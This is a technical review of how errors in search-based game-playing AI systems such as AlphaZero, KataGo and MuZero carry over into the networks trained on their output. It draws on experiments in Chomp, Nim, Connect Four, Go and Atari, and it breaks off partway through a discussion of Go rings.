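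KataGo never solved the original version of puzzle C.3, even with more than 200,000 visits. The only winning move is K1. According to Haque, Husna and colleagues, the policy gives K1 a probability of about 10 per cent, and gives three losing moves 35, 17 and 11 per cent. The search tries K1 but estimates White's chances at less than 40 per cent after any move, although White can force a win. Any student trained on this teacher's output for the position would learn the same error.

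KataGo also made mistakes in some simple endgames, especially those with long corridors, which are narrow strips of empty points open to a player at one end. Husna and Müller found that the network had not learned the relative values of moves into these corridors and often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. In matches from 120 positions that White could win, the solver won all 120 as White, while KataGo won 109 and lost 11.

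One possible explanation is the training objective. In 345 of the simplified C.11 positions, one incentive was better than all the others. The strong policy chose a winning move in all of them, but chose the move with the best incentive in only 72.8 per cent. When several moves win, a search that mainly maximizes the chance of winning gives little preference to the most valuable one, so the student learns little about the difference from its visit counts. In a puzzle that White wins by half a point, that difference can decide the game. KataGo also trains on the final score, which should reduce this problem but evidently does not remove it.

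If that explanation is right, the student inherits an indifference that its teacher's search horizon did not cause. Husna and Müller did not test it, and another possible explanation is that composed puzzles are too unlike KataGo's training games. Games small enough to solve from the first move avoid this problem. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests two such games, Connect Four and Chomp.

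## Connect Four, Chomp and Nim: strong play that misses the exact strategy

In Connect Four and on small Chomp boards, a solver can check every move of the game, and in Nim a short calculation does the same. These games therefore show where the full AlphaZero loop departs from perfect play and give some evidence on whether the search or the network is responsible.

### Chomp and its winning moves

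Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares whose upper-left square is poisoned. Players take turns removing any remaining square, along with every square that is neither above it nor to its left. The player who has to take the poisoned square loses.

Chomp is an impartial game, which means that both players have the same moves in any position. Every position in such a game has a Grundy number, the smallest whole number (counting from 0) that does not appear among the Grundy numbers of the positions one move away. On a 2×2 board, the calculation takes four steps:

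| Squares left | Positions one safe move away | Grundy number |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned square only | None | 0 |
| Poisoned square and one neighbour | Poisoned square only (0) | 1 |
| Poisoned square and both neighbours | Poisoned square and one neighbour (1) | 0 |
| All four | Poisoned square and one neighbour (1); poisoned square and both neighbours (0) | 2 |

Every move from a position numbered 0 leads to a nonzero position, and at least one move from any nonzero position leads to a 0. A player who always leaves the opponent a 0 therefore eventually leaves only the poisoned square. On the 2×2 board, the player first takes the square diagonally opposite the poisoned one. The opponent then takes one of the two squares next to the poisoned one, and the player takes the other.

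The same first move wins on any larger square board. It leaves a row and a column of equal length, and the player then answers each of the opponent's moves in one with the matching move in the other. Mathematicians know no such rule for rectangles in general. On a 9×10 board, only 2 of the 90 possible first moves win, and on a 10×11 board only 1 of 110 does.

### How plain AlphaZero played

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained agents on Chomp and Connect Four. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The starting player can force a win by opening in the centre column.

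Each agent played 60 games against itself, spread over three training runs. The researchers also tested the agents on positions reached by random legal moves. In Chomp, they counted only positions with a winning move.

| Game | Training | Perfect games | Moves matching the solver | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% of 2,165 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% of 2,153 | 43 of 56 |
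| Chomp 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% of 800 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | With recent positions | 0 of 60 | 48.3% of 563 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% of 1,123 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% of 1,021 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | With recent positions | 0 of 60 | 46.3% of 685 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% of 793 | 29 of 35 |

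The Connect Four percentages make the play look worse than it was, because the solver always picks the fastest win and the slowest loss. In one game listed move by move in the paper, plain AlphaZero differed from the solver on 8 of 39 moves. Three only changed how soon the game would end. The other five changed the result under perfect play, starting with the first disc, which turned a win into a loss. The first player still won because the second player later lost that advantage.

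In Chomp, every counted mistake turns a winning position into a losing one. Plain AlphaZero got the first move wrong in all 60 games on both boards. In one 10×11 game, the first three moves were all mistakes and left 32 of the 110 squares. After that, the agent found a winning move whenever one existed. In a 9×10 game, the last mistake came on the ninth move. Late in the game, a search of 800 simulations per move can often reach the end, so the training targets depend less on the value network's estimates.

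On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, plain AlphaZero found every winning move in the games the paper lists. It played the copying strategy, which shows that the program worked and that the network could learn a simple winning pattern.

However, the Chomp agents learned from only 7,000 games and the Connect Four agents from 14,000, so the results don't show what AlphaZero would miss after millions of games.

### Adding the solver's moves to the training

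Kong and colleagues then added a third term to the usual policy and value losses, which penalises the network for giving the solver's best moves a low probability. They kept the network design, the search settings and the method for setting the other targets the same, but the self-play games could still change as the network changed.

On the 10×11 Chomp board, this was enough for the agents to play 60 perfect games. The same agents missed a winning move in 6 of the 35 random positions, so they had learned to win from the start without learning the whole game. On the 9×10 board, they matched the solver in every random position but played only 34 perfect games. The random samples are small. Play in Connect Four improved much less.

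The 10×11 result suggests that the network's design was not the main obstacle on that board. A network of the same kind learned to play the right moves throughout a game when those moves were identified in training, but not when it was trained on the search's visit shares alone.

But the experiment does not show why. Kong and colleagues did not check the search's targets against the solver or vary the number of simulations. The search may have stopped too early, or a weak network may have guided it badly, and more training might have fixed either problem. They also reported one match rate per agent rather than separate rates for the raw policy and the search, so we cannot tell how many errors the two shared.

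The value targets were also flawed. In plain AlphaZero's Connect Four games, 117 of the 814 positions (14 per cent) that the solver scored as lost for the player to move ended in a win for that player. When this happens in training, the value network learns that a lost position is good. On the two Chomp boards, the share was 3 to 4 per cent, which is too low to explain the poor play there by itself.

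A single late mistake can mislabel most of the positions in a game. With the solver's moves added, 149 of 1,065 lost positions on the 9×10 board ended in a win, a higher share than for plain AlphaZero. In the 26 imperfect games, the first mistake came after about 12 moves on average, when the second player had already faced about six lost positions. If the second player then won each game, all six would count as wins, giving a total of about 26 × 6 = 156, close to the observed 149.

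Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network without using final results in this way. Their program does no tree search during training and sets each position's target to the best value available one move ahead, so a blunder later in the same game does not change the target. They compared it with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, using exact solvers and the same number of training examples. The simpler method learned more accurate values, although MCTS still helped turn those values into strong moves. The two methods also explored the games differently, so the better targets may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

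### Nim and the difficulty of parity

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) attribute most of the failure to the network. They studied Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of tokens from one heap, and whoever takes the last token wins.

The Grundy number of a Nim position is called the nim-sum. A player can check whether it is zero by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110. Every column contains two 1s, an even number, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move loses.

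Parity is whether a count is odd or even. Changing a single digit reverses it, so someone who sees every heap but one may know nothing about who is winning. In chess, by contrast, seeing part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. A network that improves by learning partial patterns therefore has little to start from in Nim.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 tokens, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and then 13. The program's searches used 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move. Its value network identified the winner in about 90 per cent of five-heap positions and just over 60 per cent of six-heap positions. With seven heaps, the value network was about as accurate as random guessing, and the policy was hardly better than random. The program's rating against its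 own earlier versions still rose for much of the training.

They call a player that wins from the starting position a champion, and one that finds the best move in every position an expert. One of their examples is a Nim board with one heap of two tokens and a hundred heaps of one. A player can win by memorising the first move, removing the heap of two. All later moves are forced, so the player can win without understanding parity.

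In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven tokens from the last heap. The policy assigned a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. After 65,536 simulations, the search had visited the winning move once, and after 4.2 million, about nine times.

The low prior was one reason, but the value network must also have wrongly evaluated the position after the winning move. The search gave low values to all the moves that the policy favoured, so one good estimate for the winning move would have attracted more simulations.

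With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. This move received 3 of the first 64 simulations, but 54 per cent of 65,536 and 99 per cent of 4.2 million. The training search for six heaps ran only 60 simulations. In this position, a search that short would have trained the network to give the winning move little weight, while one a thousand times longer would have favoured it. A short search can therefore produce a bad training target in Nim, although Zhou and Riis did not report whether this position came up in training.

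They ran two experiments to separate the network's effect from that of the rest of the loop. In the first, they replaced the network on the five-heap board with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy, and the policy table was right about twice as often as the policy network. The rest of the loop stayed the same, so much of the policy's error came from the network.

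But the value table was no more accurate than the value network. The nim-sum also determines the winner, so if parity were the whole problem, the value network should have struggled too. It may have memorised many positions, since the board has only 3,840 possible ones. A table has no difficulty with parity, so its remaining errors must come from poor targets or from positions that training seldom visited.

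In the second experiment, each player had separate heaps. Parity no longer matters in this game, and the best strategy is to remove one token at a time. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. The result fits the parity explanation, but the new game is also much easier in other ways.

### Showing the network earlier positions

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proposed giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. A player who has just left a nim-sum of zero then needs to look only at what the opponent changed. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, and the opponent reduces the 5 to a 4. In binary, 101 becomes 100, so only the last digit changes. The player can restore the nim-sum to zero by changing the same digit in another heap, in this case by reducing the 3 to a 2, which leaves heaps of 2, 4 and 6.

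Riis tested the idea on 20 heaps of up to 15 tokens, using a million examples labelled with all the correct replies. A network that received only the current position found a correct reply about 8 per cent of the time. A network of nearly the same design that received both positions did so more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The experiment involved no search or self-play, and Riis reported a single training run for each version.

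The first network's teacher made no mistakes, so the network's failure is strong evidence for Zhou and Riis's explanation. Training on correct moves was enough for perfect games in 10×11 Chomp but not in 20-heap Nim. The Nim test also covered many more kinds of position than a perfect Chomp player meets. Riis proved that a restricted kind of shallow network cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size, but the proof does not apply to the networks in these experiments.

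When Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp agents the three most recent positions, the share of matching moves fell from 60.9 to 48.3 per cent on the 9×10 board and stayed about the same on the 10×11 board. In random positions, these agents did worse than plain AlphaZero on both boards.

Kong and colleagues note that a Nim move changes one heap, while a Chomp move can remove a large block of squares and alter the rest of the game in complicated ways. Comparing two Chomp positions therefore does not reveal a simple reply. Riis's method also works only after the player has left a position numbered 0, and in every game the Chomp agents missed their chance to do that on the first move.

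### When the policy and the value network disagree

An agent can play perfectly even if its network is faulty. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe for 500,000 games, with 25 simulations per move. The agent quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent. They then checked its value network on every legal position.

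In some positions, the policy picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training does not prevent this, because no term in its loss function compares the two outputs. The value network was confidently wrong in about 4 per cent of positions, and its errors were largest in positions that appeared rarely or never in training.

The search hides such an error. Suppose a player can complete a line of three on the next move. The policy gives that move a high prior, so an early simulation tries it. The move ends the game, so the search records a win from the rules without consulting the value network. Most of the remaining simulations follow the same move, and the agent plays it. The value network's mistake about the original position matters only if a search from an earlier position stops there. In tic-tac-toe, even a short search usually reaches the end of the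 game.

The search solves this position, as it does in Leela's shallow endgame mistakes, so a lack of experience with such positions explains the error better than a blind spot inherited from the search. When Grupen and colleagues started the training games from random positions, the large value errors almost disappeared.

Those agents nevertheless scored worse on the researchers' measure of disagreement, which turns the values of the positions one move ahead into probabilities and compares them with the policy. Because values range only from −1 to 1, the better of two legal moves can get a probability of at most 88 per cent. A policy that correctly gives that move 99 per cent then counts as partly misaligned, so a high score does not prove that either the policy or the values are wrong.

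Search can also hide the opposite fault, a bad policy with a good value network. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a chess position built to work like a small game of Nim. The policy gave 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. The value network rated the position after the winning move much higher, and the search switched to that move within three simulations.

To find hidden value errors in Connect Four, Grupen and colleagues had a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself, repeatedly choosing the move its search ranked lowest. This led it into positions that normal training had probably neglected. Although the agent had trained on 7.5 million games, they found 52,768 different late-game positions where its value network was badly wrong. They kept only positions with large errors, so this count is not an error rate. They then trained a new agent that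 sometimes chose moves using only the value network and also learned from rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions. Its average squared error on the same Connect Four positions was 1.29, compared with 2.36 for the original.

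## Training with the search deliberately cut short

Ruoss and colleagues gave their chess teacher up to ten times as long per move and saw no clear change in the student, but the teacher already solved nearly every test puzzle with the shortest search. A more direct test severely limits the teacher's search, trains a new student at each limit and compares the students without search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues ran this test with MuZero on eight tasks in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

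### How MuZero searches without the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, which has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the last few frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. MCTS then runs on hidden states instead of real positions. MuZero is trained only to predict the right rewards, values and policies over the next five actions, so its hidden states don't have to reproduce the screen.

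Errors in the learned model can build up along a line of play, so a longer search is not always better. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving in Go with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari games, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations.

### Eight tasks and five depth limits

Hamrick and colleagues capped the search at 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it uncapped, and kept the number of simulations the same. A simulation that reached the cap stopped and returned the value network's estimate for that hidden state. At a depth of 1, the search compared actions by their immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. The search supplied the training targets and chose the actions during training, but the policy network acted without search at test time.

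The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between search depth and the student's reward. A value of +1 would mean that reward always rose with depth, and −1 that it always fell.

| Task | Goal | Simulations per move | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 Go | Beat Pachi, a program of strong amateur level | 150 | +0.96 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets, where a wrong push may be irreversible | 25 | +0.59 |
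| Acrobot | Swing up and balance a double pendulum | 50 | +0.55 |
| Ms. Pacman | Clear a maze of food while avoiding ghosts | 50 | +0.52 |
| Humanoid | Make a simulated human figure stand | 50 | −0.01 |
| Cheetah | Make a simulated cheetah run | 50 | −0.14 |
| Hero | Guide a rescuer through a mine | 50 | −0.27 |
| Minipacman | Play a simplified Ms. Pacman in changing mazes | 10 | −0.88 |

The correlations for Humanoid, Cheetah and Hero are small enough to be chance. In Minipacman, deeper search produced worse students.

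A correlation shows how consistent an effect is, not how large. Hamrick and colleagues described the effect of depth as small in most tasks, and found that a two-step search gave reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. They compared performance with that of the raw policy from uncapped training, played without search, which is a modest standard in Go. That policy won 40 per cent of its games against Pachi, while full MuZero, which also searches during play, won 72 per cent. In Sokoban, the raw policy solved 85 per cent of levels and full MuZero solved 97 per cent.

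The number of simulations mattered more consistently than depth. In a separate experiment, students trained with more simulations generally earned more reward in every task, although very large numbers hurt performance in many. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with only 6 simulations per move, too few to try all 8 actions. It still learned an effective policy, but training with more simulations gave much higher scores.

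### Separating the search's targets from its choice of positions

A search can influence a student through the targets it supplies and the positions it leads to. Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects by using a full search for some purposes and a one-step search or the raw policy for others. They scaled the scores so that a random starting policy was at 0 and full MuZero at 100 per cent.

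| Version | Training targets | Actions in training | Actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step search | Raw policy | Raw policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Raw policy | Raw policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step search | Full search | Raw policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Raw policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

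By this measure, the full search helped the student about as much by choosing positions as by supplying targets. But the first row's model was trained to predict only one step ahead, while the others were trained to predict five, so the gains over the first row may partly come from a better model.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the medians do not show. In Sokoban, the Data version scored 0 and the Learn version 69.4 per cent, so the student learned nothing useful from one-step targets even when a full search chose the actions. In Hero and Minipacman, the Data version scored highest, at 109.4 and 104.9 per cent. One-step targets were good enough in these two games, and the benefit of a deep search came from the positions it reached.

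In Acrobot, the Learn version scored about 0. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the network to reconstruct its observations, the same version began to earn rewards. This suggests that a poor learned model caused the low score, since the search method had not changed.

When search was removed only at test time, the student kept most of MuZero's performance in six of the tasks, but only 32.6 per cent in Acrobot and 55.5 per cent in Go. In these two tasks, the student still lacked much of the search's advantage after distillation, and it may also have inherited errors.

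### Searching the actions that the policy neglects

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search in trained agents, for every task except Go. This search tries every action at one depth before going deeper and does not use the prior. It keeps the highest value found along each branch, whereas MCTS takes an average, and then plays the action with the highest value.

Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations can try each one once, but choosing the action that looked best was much worse than playing the raw policy's choice. Performance also collapsed when the exact simulator replaced the learned model, so the value network is the likely source of the errors.

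They attribute this to the value network being less accurate for actions the policy seldom takes. MCTS rarely visits those actions because their priors are low, so the errors stay hidden. Breadth-first search visits all of them, and taking the maximum then tends to select the action whose value the network overestimates most. Taking the maximum also produces the horizon effect in chess.

These errors resemble those that Grupen and colleagues found in Connect Four by making an agent play its worst-ranked moves. They come from gaps in the training data, and a depth limit on the teacher is not needed to explain them. But the experiment changed the prior, the averaging and the final choice at once, so it cannot show how much of the collapse each change caused.

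### Why a shallow search can teach long-range play

If students simply inherited their teacher's horizon, training on a two-step search should have produced a student blind to anything three steps away. Such a student could hardly solve most Sokoban levels, where a bad push may ruin the puzzle many moves later.

The capped search avoids this because its value estimates include information from beyond the cap. In Sokoban and the Atari games, each value target is the sum of the rewards from the next 10 real steps and the search's estimate for the position reached. A two-step search that ends on such an estimate therefore accounts for rewards up to 12 steps away. Repeated rounds of training add information from later steps.

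In Go, the value target blends estimates from all later positions with the result of the game. With m moves left, the result has a weight of 0.99^(m−1), or 55 per cent when 60 moves remain. A two-step search guided by these values therefore differs greatly from the 4-ply search in the trapped-queen example, which relies on a material count that never improves.

The experiment is good evidence that a shallow tree need not produce a short-sighted student when the estimate at the cut-off is continually trained on real outcomes. It does not test a teacher whose estimate is fixed.

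### Errors that average reward can hide

The result does not rule out inherited errors, even when the teacher is learning. Suppose 3 per cent of Sokoban levels contain a trap that only a deep search reveals, and the two-step student fails all of them. Its success rate would drop by at most 3 percentage points. Separate training runs with an uncapped search produced raw policies that solved from 77 to 88 per cent of levels, so the drop would not stand out from the variation between runs. Repeating the experiment and scoring errors by decision depth could reveal it.

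Comparing each student with one from uncapped training also hides any error that both make. Those errors could be large in Ms. Pacman, where a trained agent's score more than doubled when Hamrick and colleagues gave it the exact simulator and 625 simulations per move. Part of that gain is unfair because the simulator includes information the agent cannot observe, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. But the usual agent was clearly far from the best possible play.

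The results are also ambiguous for tasks where depth did help. In Go, students trained on deeper searches were almost always better, as we would expect if students inherit blind spots from shallow searches. But every student trained for the same number of steps, so deeper searches may have given better targets and faster learning, and more training might have closed the gap.

High training reward is also weak evidence of how a policy will handle positions outside the training set. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents to cross a small grid through gaps in two walls. When they swapped the sides the gaps were on, the standard search kept following the old route and did badly even with larger search budgets. A search that built deeper trees and never revisited a position within a line of search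 found the new route with a small budget. The network's error came from training on one layout, so the reward on that layout could not have revealed it.

### An Atari planner with nothing beyond its horizon

An earlier paper, *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014), used a teacher with no value estimate. The teacher was plain UCT, run on the game emulator. For each decision in most games, it simulated 10,000 lines of play, each up to 300 steps long, and averaged the rewards it collected. It ignored anything after step 300, so it scored an action that would lose a life 350 steps later as harmless. It planned again at every step, so it could detect the danger 50 steps later, though perhaps too late to avoid it.

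The planner took seconds per decision, far too slow for real-time play. Guo and colleagues therefore used its games to train convolutional networks that saw only the last four frames. They compared three kinds of student:

- **Values:** the network learned the planner's score for every action in 800 games.
- **Choices:** the network learned only the planner's chosen action in those games.
- **Interleaved:** the network trained on choices from 200 of the planner's games. It then played the next 200 games itself while the planner marked the action it would have chosen at each step. They repeated this until there were 800 games.

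| Game | Planner | Values | Choices | Interleaved | Interleaved, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 2,405 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 5,702 |
| Breakout | 406 | 143 | 175 | 215 | 380 |
| Enduro | 788 | 566 | 558 | 601 | 741 |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 12,755 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 20,025 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 1,024 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 2,995 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 441 | 672 | 670 | 692 |

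The greedy version always took the network's preferred action. It beat the planner in Q*bert and came close to it in most other games, with Space Invaders the clear exception. The students' ordinary scores therefore make the loss from distillation look larger than it was.

The planner's horizon mattered in at least one game. In a reply to reviewers that NeurIPS published with the paper, Guo and colleagues said they had to extend the horizon to 400 steps in Enduro for the planner to beat DQN, the leading real-time Atari program of the time. They did not report results for a student trained on the 300-step planner in that game, which could have shown whether the student inherited the planner's weakness.

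The reply does include a related test. A reviewer suggested training on the rewards that actually followed in each game, which would avoid what Guo and colleagues called "the bias of truncated trajectories". The resulting student did worse than the one trained on the planner's choices in every game, and worse than the one trained on the planner's values in every game except Seaquest.

Removing the horizon from the targets therefore did not help overall, but it also removed the comparison between actions. A finished game gives a value only for the action taken, while the planner scores every available action. With 800 games, losing that comparison hurt more than the horizon did. Guo and colleagues expected the untruncated rewards to work better than the planner's scores with much more data.

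They also found that doubling the training data barely helped the student trained on the planner's own games but significantly improved the interleaved student. Much of the first student's weakness therefore came from reaching positions that the planner had avoided, a problem that a longer horizon would not have fixed.

### Copying the whole search or only its successes

The choice of which branches to copy can also pass on a search's limits. Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, trained a robot to pack objects onto a shelf or stack them. Their starting data only showed single objects being picked up and placed. MCTS in a physics simulator then searched for complete plans, such as placing a mug first because another object would later need its support.

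Each action is a grasp and a placement, both continuous, so the search cannot try them all. A policy network proposes candidates, and the search adds more of them to a state as it visits that state more often. The researchers periodically retrained the policy and a value network on the search tree. In the test, the policy proposed actions and the value network picked one, with no search.

Researchers trained one policy to copy only the actions in successful plans and another to copy every action in the search tree that the robot could physically carry out, including those in plans that never reached the goal. Later searches succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time with the first policy and 52.8 per cent with the second.

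Saha and colleagues argue that copying only successes discards partial plans that made good progress. If a limited search fails to finish a promising plan, a policy trained only on successes has no example of it and becomes less likely to propose its actions again. Keeping every feasible action leaves those actions available, and the value network's estimates determine which one is chosen.

The comparison is suggestive at best. The second policy had 8,655 training examples and the first had 1,868, so the amount of data could explain the difference. The results varied widely, by ±24.9 points for the first policy and ±38.9 for the second. Because the test measured success in a later search, it does not show how well either policy acts alone.

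The value network can still learn the search's errors. Its target for an action is the share of explored continuations that reached the goal. If the search tries four continuations and misses the one that works, the target is 0. Training weights each target by log(1 + n), where n is the number of continuations, so a target based on 4 of them counts for less than half as much as one based on 40. This weighting reduces the influence of a wrong target from a short search but does not correct it.

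Limiting the range of actions in the search had a larger effect on the student. After training with the full method, the student solved 80 per cent of new shelf-packing tasks without search, but it solved none when the training search had considered only a fixed set of 16 candidate actions in each state. The restricted search found an average of 133 successful plans in training, against 463 for the full method. A shortage of plans does not fully explain the failure, because a different planner found only 12 and its student still solved 13 per cent of the new tasks. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the value network, which was trained on too few alternatives to choose well among new ones.

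## Moves and shapes that superhuman Go programs misjudge

Superhuman Go programs can fail in at least two ways. The policy network may give a good move such a low prior that the search hardly tries it. Or the value network may wrongly estimate whether a group of stones is safe, so the search tries sensible moves but evaluates them incorrectly.

Neither failure is strictly a horizon effect, because the decisive consequence may lie within the depth searched. The program can assign a misread group the wrong value at every depth until the stones are captured.

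Self-play can preserve both errors. A move that the search never tries keeps its low prior, and when both players misread a group, the result of the game may confirm the misreading.

### Training KataGo on one famous problem

Many players consider problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection from 1713, the hardest Go problem ever composed. David Wu, KataGo's creator, says in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the main difficulty of this whole-board problem is a string of more than a dozen stones in atari. If the opponent captures the string at the wrong time, they lose a race between larger groups. This almost never happens in ordinary games, and programs trained on those games misjudge it badly.

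In 2019, Wu trained KataGo on the problem and described the experiment in a blog post for Jane Street, a trading firm. Before this training, KataGo had missed many of the key moves, and as far as he knew, so had every earlier program. He started from KataGo's strongest network, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, and ran self-play for a week on 28 graphics processors.

About 70 per cent of the games started from positions in the problem. The rest were ordinary games, which kept KataGo from losing its general strength. One in six of the problem games began at the problem's starting position, and the others began partway through lines from human solutions or from KataGo's own analysis. KataGo received only the positions, not the moves people thought best. Wu also set komi, the points White receives for moving second, close to KataGo's estimate of a fair value at the time, so that a one-point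 mistake could decide the game.

KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, although one of the strangest, the guzumi, appeared only in the last few days. KataGo also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2.

The training continued from an existing network and used much the same search method, so neither the network nor the search had made these moves impossible to learn. Ordinary self-play had not led to the right positions. But this was one informal run, and the lines from human solutions may have helped a great deal. Wu left open whether KataGo would have explored enough if every problem game had begun at the starting position. The run also does not show how much of the original failure came from low priors rather than bad value estimates, because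 the training could correct both.

In a few lines KataGo's estimate was still far from the one it reached after playing the line out, and in others it still needed at least tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Volunteers continued the training. By about February 2022, according to Go Magic, they had trained KataGo on the problem for a total of eleven months and had a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by a point.

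Even after long training, KataGo made mistakes close to the lines it had trained on. An analyst on the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021) tried one sequence in a different order, which KataGo had apparently seldom explored because the original order works better for White. In a series of self-play games from the resulting position, about half contained mistakes, and more simulations did not reliably reduce their number.

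### Starting games from known blind spots

Wu later made supplied positions a regular part of KataGo's training. According to KataGo's training notes, one major run used no outside data for its first 117 days, then tried limited amounts in the last 40. Wu, posting as lightvector (2021), described the later routine in the forum thread *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*. Every month or so, he gave the training system a set of game records, and KataGo started self-play games from positions in them. He also asked users to send known blind spots in joseki, the standard corner opening sequences.

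Suppose KataGo gives the best reply in a joseki a prior of one in ten thousand. If a training game starts just after that reply, the search no longer has to find it. The value network learns from the results that the position is good for the player who made the reply. A later search that tries the reply even once then finds a high value, and the reply's prior can rise. KataGo still evaluates the move itself, so a bad move suggested by a user should not end up with a high prior.

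*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14 per cent of KataGo's self-play games start from unusual positions. Starting from these positions improves KataGo's play in complicated joseki, but someone has to notice a blind spot before the method can address it.

KataGo also misjudged many positions on the 9x9 board. Its evaluations of opening lines kept changing, and it kept refuting its own play. Wu trained a network for a few months on 9x9 games alone, including many of the misjudged positions. The new network was much better, but it still estimated win rates of around 70 per cent in many side lines. With perfect play and a komi that rules out draws, every position is either a certain win or a certain loss, so these estimates show that the network had not resolved those positions.

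A KataGo release from October 2025 added an experimental remedy for use during analysis. If a user plays out a line and the search finds a move it had missed, the program retains that discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position. This would help in cases like ez4u's ladder, where the search found the escape only after somebody had played it on the board. The remedy changes only the search, so the network's prior for the missed move stays as low as before.

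### An opponent trained against a frozen KataGo

Researchers can also look for unnoticed blind spots by training a program, called an adversarial policy, to beat one particular opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained one against KataGo networks that did not change during the games.

The adversary started from random weights and learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, with three main differences:

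- It played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves.
- When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's policy network to predict the reply.
- It faced weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest network with more and more search.

The adversary's first successful strategy depended on the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers blocked this by letting KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. They then trained a second adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

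The second adversary builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join into a ring, which the adversary gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group in the middle, as an amateur would, but it does not detect the danger and loses all of it.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
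|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two results come from 50 games each, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points. Still, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it does not win by playing better Go in general.

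For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring, by which time the stones could not be saved. If 10 million visits often fail to correct the network's judgement, a training search of a thousand or two will usually produce a target that repeats the mistake.

Search depth matters to some extent. *Positional adversarial training*, a web page by the same research group, explains that the adversary keeps many liberties on the stones around the ring. KataGo then has to search further ahead to detect the loss in time to prevent it, which fits the adversary's lower win rate against longer searches. But the search goes wrong because the value network rates each position along the way as safe. If the network judged the ring correctly, KataGo would not need to search that far.

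### Why rings are difficult

Wu's explanation starts with how players judge eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds, and a group with two real eyes cannot be captured. An eye is false if the opponent can cut off and capture some of the surrounding stones. As a rule of thumb, an eye away from the edge is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it.

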